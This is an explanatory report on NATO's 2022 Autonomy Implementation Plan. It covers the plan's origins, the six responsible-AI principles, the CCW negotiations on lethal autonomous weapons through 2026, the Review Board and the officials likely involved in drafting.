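# NATO's 2022 Autonomy Implementation Plan and the officials behind it

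## What the plan is and which NATO policies led to it

The Autonomy Implementation Plan is NATO's policy on autonomous systems, meaning machines such as drones and robotic vehicles that carry out some tasks without a person directing each step. The defence ministers of NATO's then 30 member states endorsed it on 13 October 2022. NATO published a short summary listing its goals for such systems and extending to them six principles for the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) that ministers had adopted a year earlier. The full plan does not appear to be public. When NATO announced the ministers' decisions, it began with a new Review Board for AI and data and mentioned the plan in one clause near the end.

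### How NATO policy binds its members

NATO decides by consensus. According to NATO, member governments do not vote but consult until they reach a decision all of them can accept. This rule applies at every level, from junior committees to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body. One government can therefore hold up a policy, or a sentence in it. The alliance's 1949 founding treaty does not require consensus. The rule is a set of practices that developed because the treaty has no voting procedure, according to the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024).

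The process produces a promise among sovereign governments. NATO cannot legislate for its members (the "Allies") or cancel a national weapons programme. Each Ally buys most of its own weapons and sets its own rules for using them. NATO does have authority over its own staffs, commands and agencies, known as the "NATO Enterprise". For example, NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, Italy, had a programme on autonomous mine countermeasures, according to *2021 Highlights*, the annual report of NATO's Science and Technology Organization. A mine-hunting robot at La Spezia comes under NATO's rules, while the same robot in the Dutch navy comes under Dutch rules.

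When NATO set up the Review Board, it specified that Enterprise bodies are to comply with the board's certification standard for responsible AI once the standard exists, while Allies may take up the board's work "on a voluntary basis".

The principles themselves bind Allies somewhat more than that. NATO's 2021 AI Strategy uses the words "Allies and NATO commit", so every member government has made a political commitment to follow the principles. The strategy also calls them a "baseline for Allies" and adds that they do not supersede existing national or international obligations. In Defense One's *NATO Readies Strategy To Steer Use Of Autonomy* (2022), David van Weel, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, similarly said the coming autonomy document would contain "common standards that we expect all the allies to adhere to". An Ally that ignored the standards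 would face complaints from the others, and perhaps trouble operating its systems alongside theirs, but no penalty.

### How autonomy differs from AI

NATO's scientists define AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that typically require human intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military* (Gray and Ertan, 2021), a study for the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, quotes this definition and notes that it is broad. It covers both decades-old "knowledge-based" systems, which follow if-then rules that human experts wrote, and newer "data-based" systems, which find statistical patterns in large sets of examples. The study's example of a data-based system is a surveillance drone whose image-recognition model learned from labelled photographs to spot mobile missile bases.

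MCDC's *Policy Guidance Autonomy in Defence Systems*, produced by a multinational military project in 2013–2014, defines autonomy as the extent to which a system, or one of its functions, can operate with varying levels of human oversight. A machine can therefore be autonomous in steering and fully dependent on a person for everything else. The guidance contrasts autonomy with "automatic" functioning, which needs fixed inputs and rules and gives defined outputs, whereas an autonomous system can still reach its goal in unpredictable surroundings. A car's navigation system meets this technical standard because it reroutes around a traffic jam without asking the driver, though few drivers would call it autonomous. The example comes from *Machines Do Not Think*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-linked air power centre.

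AI can be used with little or no autonomy, as when software marks objects in a photograph and an analyst decides what to do about them. Whether a weapon can be autonomous without AI depends on how both terms are defined. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", which does not mention AI. A defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles according to fixed rules can be autonomous under the American definition and merely automatic under the multinational one, and it contains AI only if rule-based software counts as AI.

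NATO applies the six principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", but its public summary defines neither "AI-enabled" nor "autonomous systems", so an Ally could plausibly treat the gun as outside the policy. Allies also had no shared definition that would settle the question. Gray and Ertan found that they used different thresholds for "true autonomy". In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared the official definitions of states and international organisations, including NATO. They found that each definition focuses on different aspects of the weapons and so leads to a different approach to the ethical and legal problems.

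### From the 2019 roadmap to the 2022 plan

Autonomy became a formal NATO priority in 2019. That October, defence ministers approved a roadmap for "emerging and disruptive technologies", according to *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020), a report from the office of NATO's Chief Scientist. The alliance's leaders agreed the roadmap at their London meeting in December. NATO's chronology, *Innovation and technology*, lists the seven original areas as data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. Data has since come off the list as a mature field and other areas have joined, but autonomy was still there in April 2025, when Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* (2025) set out the current version.

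The roadmap was a programme of work and, as far as outsiders can tell, contained no rules for using the technologies. In *NATO Gearing Up to Keep the Edge*, Geoană (2021), then NATO's Deputy Secretary General, said it defined "the broad way ahead". But law and ethics were on the agenda from the start. Reding and Eaton quote Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, as saying the roadmap was meant to help Allies think through what the technologies meant for deterrence, military capabilities, "legal and ethical norms, and arms control aspects".

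The German Marshall Fund's *Innovation as Adaptation* records that white papers on each technology followed from 2020. In February 2021, defence ministers endorsed an overall strategy called "Foster and Protect". It aimed to create a coherent approach to developing and adopting technologies with both civilian and military uses, and to protect the Allies against hostile use of those technologies and adversaries' interference with their innovators. NATO said that "robust principles of responsible use" would underpin the work, but it had not yet adopted any for AI.

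The February strategy also created the slot that the autonomy plan later filled. NATO would write a separate strategy for each of the seven areas, van Weel said in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence leads NATO's new strategy for emerging and disruptive tech* (2021), and it would begin with AI and data. Autonomy had to wait, but preparation for it began almost at once:

- In March 2021 a NATO committee known by its initials as the DPRC asked the Science and Technology Organization to review existing research on autonomous technologies, as part of carrying out the February strategy. The organisation expected to deliver its final report, which also covered quantum technologies and other matters, in early 2022, according to NATO STO.
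- On 6 July 2021 the Conference of National Armaments Directors, the senior officials who handle cooperation on weapons, held an online workshop on autonomy in future military capabilities at sea, on land, in the air and in space. The invitation survives in CADSI's *NATO EDT Autonomy Workshop* (2021), a notice from Canada's defence industry association.

Neither the committee's request nor the workshop notice mentions a plan specifically for autonomy, so their connection to the 2022 document is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

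NATO adopted a "strategy" each for AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology, but an "implementation plan" for autonomy. Autonomy may have needed less because the AI Strategy had already supplied the principles. Or the title may follow the wording of the February 2021 document, whose full title calls it an "implementation strategy". The armaments directors also had an "implementation plan" for the new technologies by mid-2021.

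Ministers agreed the AI Strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO revised it in July 2024). NATO (2021) announced at the same time that strategies for all the other priority areas would follow "the same ethical approach", which largely settled the ethical content of the autonomy plan a year in advance. In June 2022 Allies recommitted to principles of responsible use in the Strategic Concept, the document that sets out NATO's main tasks. In September 2022 van Weel told reporters that NATO was still preparing the autonomy document and was about to negotiate it with Allies. According to Defense One, he also said that NATO wanted to make as much of it unclassified as possible, because secrecy would not earn the public's trust. Ministers endorsed the plan in October 2022.

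### The six principles

The AI Strategy's "Principles of Responsible Use" cover every type of military AI application, from design through operation. NATO describes each principle in a sentence or two. The drone that looks for missile bases can illustrate what people must do to follow them.

Lawfulness requires developers and users to follow national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, "as applicable". It adds no new duties. A commander may not order an attack based on the drone's report if the same attack would be unlawful based on a human scout's report. The qualification "as applicable" is there because Allies have not all joined the same treaties.

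The principle of responsibility and accountability requires people to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with "clear human responsibility". If the drone mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher and someone fires on it, a person must be accountable for the decision. NATO does not specify whether that person is the commander who trusted the identification or the developer whose model misidentified the truck. An armed force that takes the principle seriously would have to assign this responsibility before the drone flies.

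Under the principles of explainability and traceability, an application should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or national authorities should have procedures to verify and validate it. For developers, this mostly means recording which photographs the model learned from, who labelled them and how it performed in tests. Commanders need only understand the system well enough to know when to doubt it. Both are harder with data-based AI than with rule-based AI, because nobody wrote down the rules a data-based system follows.

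Reliability is the most concrete of the principles for an engineer. Every application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its developers must test its safety, security and robustness within those uses for as long as it is in service. If the drone's makers tested it only over open desert, a commander who sends it over a snow-covered city cannot rely on those tests. A software update would also call for new tests.

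Bias mitigation calls for "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in data sets and in the development and use of AI. NATO explains elsewhere in the strategy that it means bias against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. This concern applies more obviously to a system that identifies suspicious people than to one that identifies launchers. Developers have to look for bias before deployment and reduce it, but they do not have to show that none is left.

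The remaining principle, governability, covers human control, including the ability to switch a system off, and is the most important of the principles for autonomous systems. Developers and users must keep an application to its intended functions, and the application must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction". People must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system shows unintended behaviour. Disengagement presumably means stopping the current task, as opposed to shutting the machine down.

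Developers therefore have to include a stop function in the design, along with some means of noticing that a stop is needed. A commander has to arrange for someone to watch, with a working communications link and the authority to intervene. This is straightforward for a robotic vehicle on a supply road but much harder for a mine-hunting robot, which may be out of contact for much of a dive. NATO does not say that a human must detect the problem or order the stop, so a robot that recognised its own malfunction and surfaced could satisfy the principle with nobody involved at the time.

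NATO also ties the stop function narrowly to "unintended behaviour". A commander would want to call off a weapon that is behaving as its designers intended if the situation changed, for instance if the enemy unit it was tracking began to surrender. Perhaps "appropriate human-machine interaction" covers this case, but the clause on deactivation, read literally, does not.

Much therefore depends on "appropriate interaction", a loose phrase that does not require a person to approve each attack. An Ally could decide that a supervisor with a stop button is appropriate for a defensive weapon with seconds to react, but that a person must confirm every target for a drone hunting vehicles near a town. Another Ally could decide the drone case differently and still claim to respect the principle. NATO STO reported that NATO's research programme in 2021 included a study of "meaningful human control"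 of AI-based systems, a stricter term that the AI Strategy does not use. NATO probably chose the looser wording because thirty governments with different weapons and different thresholds for autonomy could all accept it. In the 2022 summary, NATO applied governability to AI-enabled autonomous systems by name but did not tighten the definition.

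## What the public summary commits NATO to

The public summary is roughly 650 words long. It opens with the opportunities and risks of autonomous systems, lists seven "desired outcomes", and adds sections on responsible use, climate policy and protecting the alliance's technological lead. Several of the promises are only to try. For example, Allies and NATO "will seek to" build trust. The firmest promises concern responsible use. NATO applies its six AI principles to autonomous systems, undertakes to align with UN guiding principles from 2019, and gives the new Review Board a role in implementing the AI principles.

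### The seven desired outcomes

NATO wrote most of the outcomes as if they had already been achieved ("Allies have developed..."), so they read like pass-or-fail tests. An outsider could look for evidence of whether the alliance has met some of them.

| Desired outcome | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Allies share an understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems | Whether an agreed text exists |
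| Allies can deploy interoperable "systems of systems" together and manage different levels of autonomy | Whether machines from several countries work together in exercises; NATO sets no standard for success |
| Allies and NATO have adopted frameworks, policies, standards and doctrine | Whether the documents exist |
| Allied forces and NATO's commands regularly hold exercises and experiments with autonomous systems | How many they hold, though "regularly" has no number attached |
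| Allies and NATO have security measures against new threats from autonomous systems | Very little, since governments keep most such measures secret |
| Allies and NATO bodies have "clear pathways" to use AI-enabled autonomous systems in line with the six principles and international law | Whether written procedures exist; their clarity is a matter of opinion |
| The public trusts the alliance to use autonomous systems responsibly | Opinion polls, though NATO names no survey and no target |

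The shared characterisation is the easiest outcome to check. Ministers listed it as something still to achieve, acknowledging that they were endorsing a policy for a category of machines they had not yet jointly defined.

The outcomes NATO lists are mostly about getting more autonomous systems into service. The exercises are meant to "drive the deployment" of such systems "at scale in our operations". Only the outcomes on clear pathways and public trust deal directly with responsible use. NATO also promises a forum where Allies can consult and exchange good practice, which is easy to deliver because it already works through committees.

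### Trust, climate and protection

NATO divides trust into "trust in technology, operational trust and public trust" without explaining the terms. Presumably they mean that engineers need evidence that a machine works, soldiers need to be willing to rely on it, and citizens need to accept its use. NATO sensibly aims for "appropriate levels" of trust, because a soldier who trusts a drone too much is also a danger. But this is only an aim, and nobody could show that NATO had failed to meet it.

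The public summary has one sentence on "green autonomy", and it contains no commitment that can be checked. NATO expects its work on autonomous systems to benefit from "aligning with" its Climate Change and Security Action Plan. That could mean machines that burn less fuel, or drones that help forces cope with a changing climate. The introduction suggests the second reading, because it lists adapting to the security effects of climate change among the opportunities of autonomy.

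The section on protection has more substance but gives no specific measures. Allies and NATO are to guard their systems against interference and deception, such as an enemy sending a drone false position signals. They are also to protect forces, populations and territory from harmful uses of autonomous systems, and to keep competitors from acquiring the alliance's technology.

NATO also warns that adversaries may try to use disinformation to create "public distrust of the military use of autonomous systems" and says that Allies will seek to prevent and counter such efforts. Honest critics of these weapons also create public distrust, and NATO does not explain how Allies would distinguish their criticism from disinformation. It does say that Allies will act within a "responsible approach" to autonomy.

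### What is missing

In the public summary, NATO sets no deadline for any outcome, gives no budget, names no office responsible for delivery and does not promise to report on progress. The full plan may well contain some of these details, since staff could hardly carry it out without a division of labour.

The summary also sets no required level of human control. The word "human" appears in it only as part of "humanitarian". It covers human control only through the loosely worded governability principle and the UN principles.

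### Autonomy without AI

NATO writes "autonomous systems" in most of the summary and uses "AI-enabled" only in the passages on the six principles, which come from the AI Strategy. So the principles do not cover an Ally's rule-based defensive gun if the Ally decides that it contains no AI.

International law would still apply to an autonomous gun that doesn't use AI. NATO says, without mentioning AI, that its use of autonomous systems "must be founded on" its norms, values and commitment to international law. The gun's owner would have to obey the law of armed conflict in any case. The UN principles would also apply if states counted the gun as a lethal autonomous weapon. But NATO's more practical demands, such as those on testing and deactivation, would not apply, and the gun would fall outside the work of the Review Board, which deals with data and AI.

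Even fewer rules apply to an unarmed machine without AI, such as a supply vehicle that follows a painted line. It is covered only by general law and whatever safety rules its owner sets. That is probably enough for the vehicle, but the gap in the rules is more of a concern for the gun. NATO could close most of that gap by adopting its own scientists' broad definition of AI, which includes rule-based software.

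### The 2019 guiding principles

The UN principles come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, according to Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), from a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, gives the full text. In short:

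- International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, and states must review the legality of new ones in line with their existing obligations.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, within a responsible chain of command, and human-machine interaction should ensure that any use is lawful.
- States should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and should assess and reduce risks during design and testing.
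- States should consider how the technology might help them comply with the law. They should not treat machines as if they were people or hamper peaceful uses of autonomy, and the CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

NATO promises to align with all of the principles but describes only two, which are among the least demanding: that humanitarian law applies, and that the CCW is an appropriate framework. Richard Moyes, who wrote the commentary for Article 36, argues that the statement about humanitarian law "adds nothing", because no state in the talks had claimed otherwise. He calls the principle endorsing the CCW a "flat note of insecurity" on which to end.

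Article 36's broader objection is that states wrote the principles to guide further talks, not as the final outcome. The principle on human-machine interaction matters most for autonomy, and Moyes calls it useful "only as a placeholder". It requires attention to the "operational context", which could mean a particular mission or something as vague as use at sea. The principles on accountability do not address the possibility that an army could authorise a weapon to act so freely that its commander is formally accountable for results they could not reasonably have controlled.

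Moyes also objects that the principles leave out human rights law, which matters when forces use weapons outside the conduct of hostilities. NATO's own principle of lawfulness does include human rights law "as applicable". But his main criticism fits NATO well, because in 2022 the alliance adopted as a standard a text whose authors had offered it as a starting point.

States do not seem to have answered Article 36 point by point. France and Germany presented the same principles as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping. The declaration urged states to promote the principles worldwide and to work on "their further elaboration and expansion", an acknowledgement that they were incomplete. In Moyes's view, the new label let the two governments claim they had delivered the political declaration they had said they would seek. Blanchard and Goussac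 note that states had adopted the principles without deciding whether a treaty, a declaration or a clarification of existing law should follow.

### What the CCW has produced since

The promise to "align" strictly covers only the 2019 principles. But NATO also said it would put its AI principles into practice "in addition and complementary to guidelines agreed or to be agreed in the CCW", so it clearly expected more guidelines and would struggle to defend a practice that contradicted them.

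An expert group open to all CCW members does most of the convention's work on lethal autonomous weapons, and it adopts its reports by consensus, as the UN (2022) recorded in the year of NATO's plan. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of these weapons' operations, and should not deploy a system that cannot comply with the law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States then asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reproduced in UN 2025), which meant writing the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

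The talks finished on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Aurel Sari quotes the agreed characterisation in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without a human operator intervening. The characterisation does not mention AI, so a rule-based gun that could also shoot down a crewed aircraft would seem to qualify.

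Sari finds the wording loose. A December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The final text requires only that the components operate together. A sensor in a network might therefore become part of an autonomous weapon because it can feed data into an attack, and might need its own legal review. This would be awkward for NATO, which wants "systems of systems" that could join one Ally's sensors to another Ally's weapons.

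The group also went further on human control than the 2019 principles had. In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The August draft set out specific measures for exercising that judgment and control and required "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability", according to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). Several of those words also appear in NATO's principles.

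In den Bosch said a few days later that the adopted version still required control and human judgement, and that its measures to reduce risk rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. These remarks come from a meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

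NATO's members read the result differently. Britain warmly welcomed it and wanted the next mandate to build on it. Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its reservations on 4 September. According to the UN's automatic transcript, its delegation said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Russia took a similar position days later, saying that human control was important but that states should decide its form.

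The CCW's review conference in November was to make the next decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly committee resolution on the subject on 29 October. The Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant conference committee had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol.

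A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference did not agree to them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries weakened the text over the week, until Russia refused even the word "negotiate" in the early hours of 21 November. States settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status undecided. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

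NATO referred to CCW guidelines, but Russia has a veto in the CCW process. That limits what the CCW can add to NATO's policy, though Allies remain free to set stricter rules for themselves. The September text is the closest so far to the guidelines NATO expected. The expert group recommended that the conference endorse it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and Turkey's statement suggests that at least one Ally would resist treating it as more than existing law.

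### The Review Board

NATO's other means of putting its principles into practice is its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. NATO asks for expertise in AI from fields including engineering, law and philosophy.

The board's main product is to be a certification standard for responsible AI, along with practical toolkits. NATO specifies a "process standard", which is for checking whether developers took the right steps, such as recording where their data came from. It would not directly measure how often a particular drone mistakes a rock for a mine.

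Within the NATO Enterprise, the people who run AI projects must also assess periodically whether they are following the six principles. The practical argument for self-assessment is that project teams know their systems best and a board of national nominees could hardly inspect them all. But the board's public terms do not specify who reviews the self-assessments, how often teams must complete them or what happens after a bad one. The terms also give the board no power to inspect a system, halt a project or penalise anyone.

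NATO also tells the board not to "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". With that instruction and no veto, the board is mainly an adviser, even on NATO's own projects. Its role in national projects is weaker still, because Allies decide whether to use its toolkits.

### A minehunting drone and a loitering munition

Two invented systems illustrate how this would work. One is an underwater drone owned by NATO's research centre in La Spezia. It carries no explosives and uses AI trained on sonar images to find mines. The other is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. It belongs to one Ally's army, and its AI can pick out armoured vehicles without an operator's help.

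All six of NATO's principles apply to both. Reliability matters most for the drone. Its makers would have to define where it works, perhaps over sandy seabeds, and test it there. Bias against groups of people is hardly a concern. The CCW principles do not apply to the drone because it is not a weapon.

The drone's project team does the checking through its self-assessment, and it must also comply with the certification standard once that exists. Suppose the team finds that it never tested the drone over rock, and the navy it supports now wants to use the drone there. The board's terms set no consequence for this. The centre's managers have the authority to keep the drone in port until the team has run the tests, because NATO owns it. If they sent it out without meeting the certification standard, they would break NATO's own rule.

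The CCW principles also cover the munition. If a commander orders it to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley, the munition selects the targets and fits the 2026 characterisation. If the commander identifies one particular column and sends the munition against it, the munition may fall outside that characterisation. In den Bosch told delegates on 4 September that a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers differs from a category of targets from which the system selects.

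The Ally's own defence ministry checks the munition. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the treaty to conduct a legal review of new weapons. Turkey, for example, has not joined. The ministry may also use the Review Board's toolkits, but is not required to.

The consequences of a failed check depend on the kind of failure. If the ministry's lawyers find that any use of the munition would be unlawful, the army may not use it. If the munition is lawful but nobody has tested it in snow, the army ought to test it or keep it out of snow, but NATO cannot make it do either. The board might never hear of the problem. Other Allies could object or refuse to operate alongside the weapon if they found out. NATO's only compulsory check therefore applies to the unarmed drone.

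## Who drafted, negotiated and endorsed the plan

NATO has not named anyone who drafted the plan, and no official seems to have claimed authorship. The text most likely came from the Emerging Security Challenges Division, which David van Weel headed at NATO's headquarters in Brussels. Governments then had about three and a half weeks to negotiate it. Ministers probably endorsed it with little or no discussion.

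### The staff behind the draft

NATO's International Staff are civil servants who support the committees where governments negotiate. In 2022 their Emerging Security Challenges Division handled innovation. In a job notice republished by Politjobs, NATO called the division the headquarters' "focal point" for innovation, cyber and several other subjects.

The division's Innovation Unit is the most likely source of the draft. NATO's 2024 vacancy notice, *Officer, Innovation Unit*, gives some idea of how the unit works. The officer prepares documents for committees, contributes to policy papers, deals with national delegations and officials in capitals, and consults other divisions, the military staff and the commands. If the autonomy plan went through this routine, many people edited it and it had no single author.

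Edward Hunter Christie has the best-documented connection to NATO's early thinking on autonomy, but he left the staff before the 2022 plan. According to an Aspen Institute biography (2021), he worked at NATO from 2014 to 2020, finishing as deputy head of the Innovation Unit. He was lead author of the 2020 white papers on AI and on autonomous technologies, and then lead consultant on the 2021 AI Strategy. He probably influenced the plan indirectly, because it took its six principles from the strategy and the autonomy white paper would have been a natural starting point. Whether he also worked on the plan itself is unknown, and the biography was last edited in November 2021, too early to settle this.

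Zoe Stanley-Lockman and Christie wrote an article about the AI Strategy for *NATO Review* in 2021. An undated biography from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, places her at a research school in Singapore. No public source connects her with the plan.

The Innovation Unit changed leaders around the time of the plan. Its first head was Rob Murray, a former British army officer whom GovCon Wire calls instrumental in developing the AI Strategy. Philip Lockwood, a lawyer who had served in the Canadian Armed Forces, joined as deputy head in 2020. NATO advertised the post of head with a deadline of 12 June 2022, according to Untalent's *Head, Innovation Unit*. Lockwood was head when Clifford Chance, his former law firm, interviewed him for *Philip Lockwood*, some time after NATO's Madrid summit at the end of that month. The interview probably dates from the second half of 2022, since he hoped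 that NATO's new venture capital fund would make its first investments "next year". He may well have been running the unit in October, but no source gives his starting date.

ITAPA's undated conference biography, *Philip Lockwood*, credits him with leading the team responsible for NATO's strategies on new and disruptive technologies. No other source comes as close to naming someone in charge of the drafting, but this doesn't show that he wrote the plan. He was hired to set up the venture fund, according to Clifford Chance, and that work seems to have taken much of his time.

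Several other officials had relevant posts:

- James Appathurai became van Weel's deputy in September 2021, and his duties included policy on emerging technologies, according to Delphi Forum's *James Appathurai*.
- Nikos Loutas headed the Data and AI Policy unit, which coordinated NATO's efforts to adopt AI in line with the six principles. This unit could have supplied the plan's passages on the principles and the Review Board. But Warsaw Security Forum's *Nikos Loutas* gives the division a name it took only later, so the biography does not establish that he already had the job in 2022.
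- Bryan Wells was NATO's Chief Scientist and chaired its Science and Technology Board, according to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2022 Highlights Report*. His organisation had undertaken in 2021 to review research on autonomy for a NATO committee, so it may have supplied evidence for the plan. Nothing links Wells himself to the wording.

The division later counted the plan among NATO's policies in its field. Nguyen (2024) listed the plan as a 2022 milestone, alongside the Review Board, in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a presentation given on the division's behalf. This supports the division's connection to the plan, but not that of any individual.

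### Van Weel's briefing and the talks with Allies

Van Weel gave the fullest public account of the plan before ministers endorsed it. On Friday 16 September 2022, he briefed reporters in Washington at a technology summit hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project. He said negotiations with Allies would start when he got back to Europe: "I think it's next week, already."

Reporters differed on how far the work had progressed. Defense One described a document "in the works and headed into negotiations". DefenseScoop's *NATO about to develop new strategy to guide members’ use of autonomous* reported that NATO was "poised to begin crafting" one. Van Weel used the future tense about the contents ("we'll be looking at responsible use of autonomy"), which may explain DefenseScoop's account.

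Defense One's account is more plausible. Governments usually negotiate over an existing text, and thirty of them could hardly have started without a draft and finished within a month. Staff probably had one by mid-September, though nobody outside NATO knows how complete it was.

Ministers endorsed the plan 27 days after the briefing. If talks began on Monday 19 September, Allies had 24 days to negotiate. But van Weel may have meant only the formal negotiation, and staff could have sounded out delegations earlier. Both news outlets had expected publication by the end of the year, so the work finished well ahead of that date.

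Allies probably agreed so quickly because they had few serious disputes, because they left out the hard questions, or both. They had already agreed the six principles in 2021, and the public summary goes no further on human control than the loose wording they accepted then. A stricter rule on when a person must approve an attack would surely have taken longer to negotiate.

NATO has not made public which committee handled the negotiation. Candidates include the DPRC, which asked for the review of autonomy research in March 2021, and the group of national armaments directors, which held a workshop on autonomy that July. The DPRC seems the better guess because it requested its review as part of carrying out the February 2021 technology strategy, from which the plan also followed. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) lists the committees that now support innovation, including the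 armaments directors and a Digital Policy Committee, but does not connect the plan with any of them.

Van Weel called the effort to keep most of the document unclassified "very not-NATO-like", though NATO had made the same effort with the AI Strategy. His argument that secrecy earns little public trust is good, but NATO only partly acted on it by publishing a short summary.

He said the moral side would be important for autonomy, as it would for human enhancement. But he also complained that armed forces were slow to take up commercial technology, and he held up Ukraine as a better example. A Ukrainian officer could mark an enemy position on a map, and AI would calculate which weapon was best placed to fire. Shells could land within 20 to 30 seconds. NATO wanted to bring such developments into its peacetime work.

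### The Innovation Board and its outside advisers

The Innovation Board brings together senior civilian and military leaders from across the NATO Enterprise to keep the innovation work of NATO's bodies consistent. Mircea Geoană chaired it in 2022 as Deputy Secretary General, according to NATO.

The board could presumably help settle disagreements, such as one between a military command and a headquarters division. It could not agree a policy on behalf of the Allies, whose governments negotiate through their own delegations. There is no public record that the board discussed the plan, though it would have been a sensible place to clear a draft before delegations saw it.

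The board also heard from the NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, 12 outside experts whom the Secretary General had appointed in 2020. At their first meeting with the board, on 28 September 2020, they stressed the importance of "strong ethical principles", as NATO reported at the time. The group's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) has chapters on NATO's start-up accelerator, its venture fund and the recruitment of talent, but none on autonomy. A new group of experts first met on 24 October 2022, eleven days after ministers had endorsed the plan, which was too late to advise on the text.

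### What ministers did on 13 October

NATO's programme for the ministers began at 8:00 with a signing ceremony for a European air defence initiative. A nuclear planning meeting followed at 9:00, and the North Atlantic Council met at 11:00 and again at 14:00.

Kajsa Ollongren, then the Dutch defence minister, outlined the agenda to her parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2022), dated 30 September. The first session would cover the war in Ukraine and deterrence, and the second would cover NATO's missions and operations. She did not mention autonomy in that letter or when she reported back on 24 October in a second *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2022).

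That second letter is five pages long and covers formal decisions as well as debates. For example, Ollongren recorded that ministers had adopted a review of Allies' military capabilities and agreed to an instruction on protecting infrastructure at sea. If they had argued about autonomous weapons, she would probably have told parliament. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2022), a briefing for legislators from member countries, also leaves out the plan, although it includes the Review Board.

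Most likely, delegations had settled the text beforehand and ministers approved it as a formality. This is an inference from the lack of any known public record of a minister raising the plan, and one may still have done so. NATO's announcement on the day referred to "the approval of NATO's first autonomy implementation plan" without making clear who had approved it. In its later chronology, the alliance says the defence ministers endorsed it.

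No Ally appears to have published what it asked for in the negotiation. SDQuébec's *Deputy Secretary General reiterates NATO’s commitment to responsible innovation in defence* (2023) reports that the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg organised a conference on responsible innovation in defence in November 2023, at which Geoană spoke. The conference shows that they were interested in the wider subject, but not what positions they had taken a year earlier.

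### Who holds these responsibilities in 2026

NATO has reorganized its innovation staff at least twice since the plan. The Emerging Security Challenges Division still had that name when it helped with the November 2023 conference, but by May 2024 it had become the Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division. Hawser (2024) reported in *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?* that van Weel left that year, after four years at NATO, to become the Dutch minister of justice and security.

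NATO then separated innovation from cyber. By October 2025 the Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments Division handled innovation policy, according to the Royal Higher Institute for Defence's *Biography Dr. Megan Edwards* (2025). Cyber went to a division for cyber and digital transformation under Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe. His photo caption in NATO's *International Staff officials* (2026) still gave his title as "Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber", so he presumably ran the combined division before the split.

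| Responsibility | October 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Division in charge of innovation | Emerging Security Challenges, under David van Weel | Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments, under Tarja Jaakkola (as of March) |
| Innovation staff | Innovation Unit, probably under Philip Lockwood | Innovation Directorate, under Nikos Loutas |
| Policies on new technologies | Innovation Unit, with a separate unit for data and AI | Innovation Policy and Ecosystems Section; Megan Edwards headed it in October 2025 |
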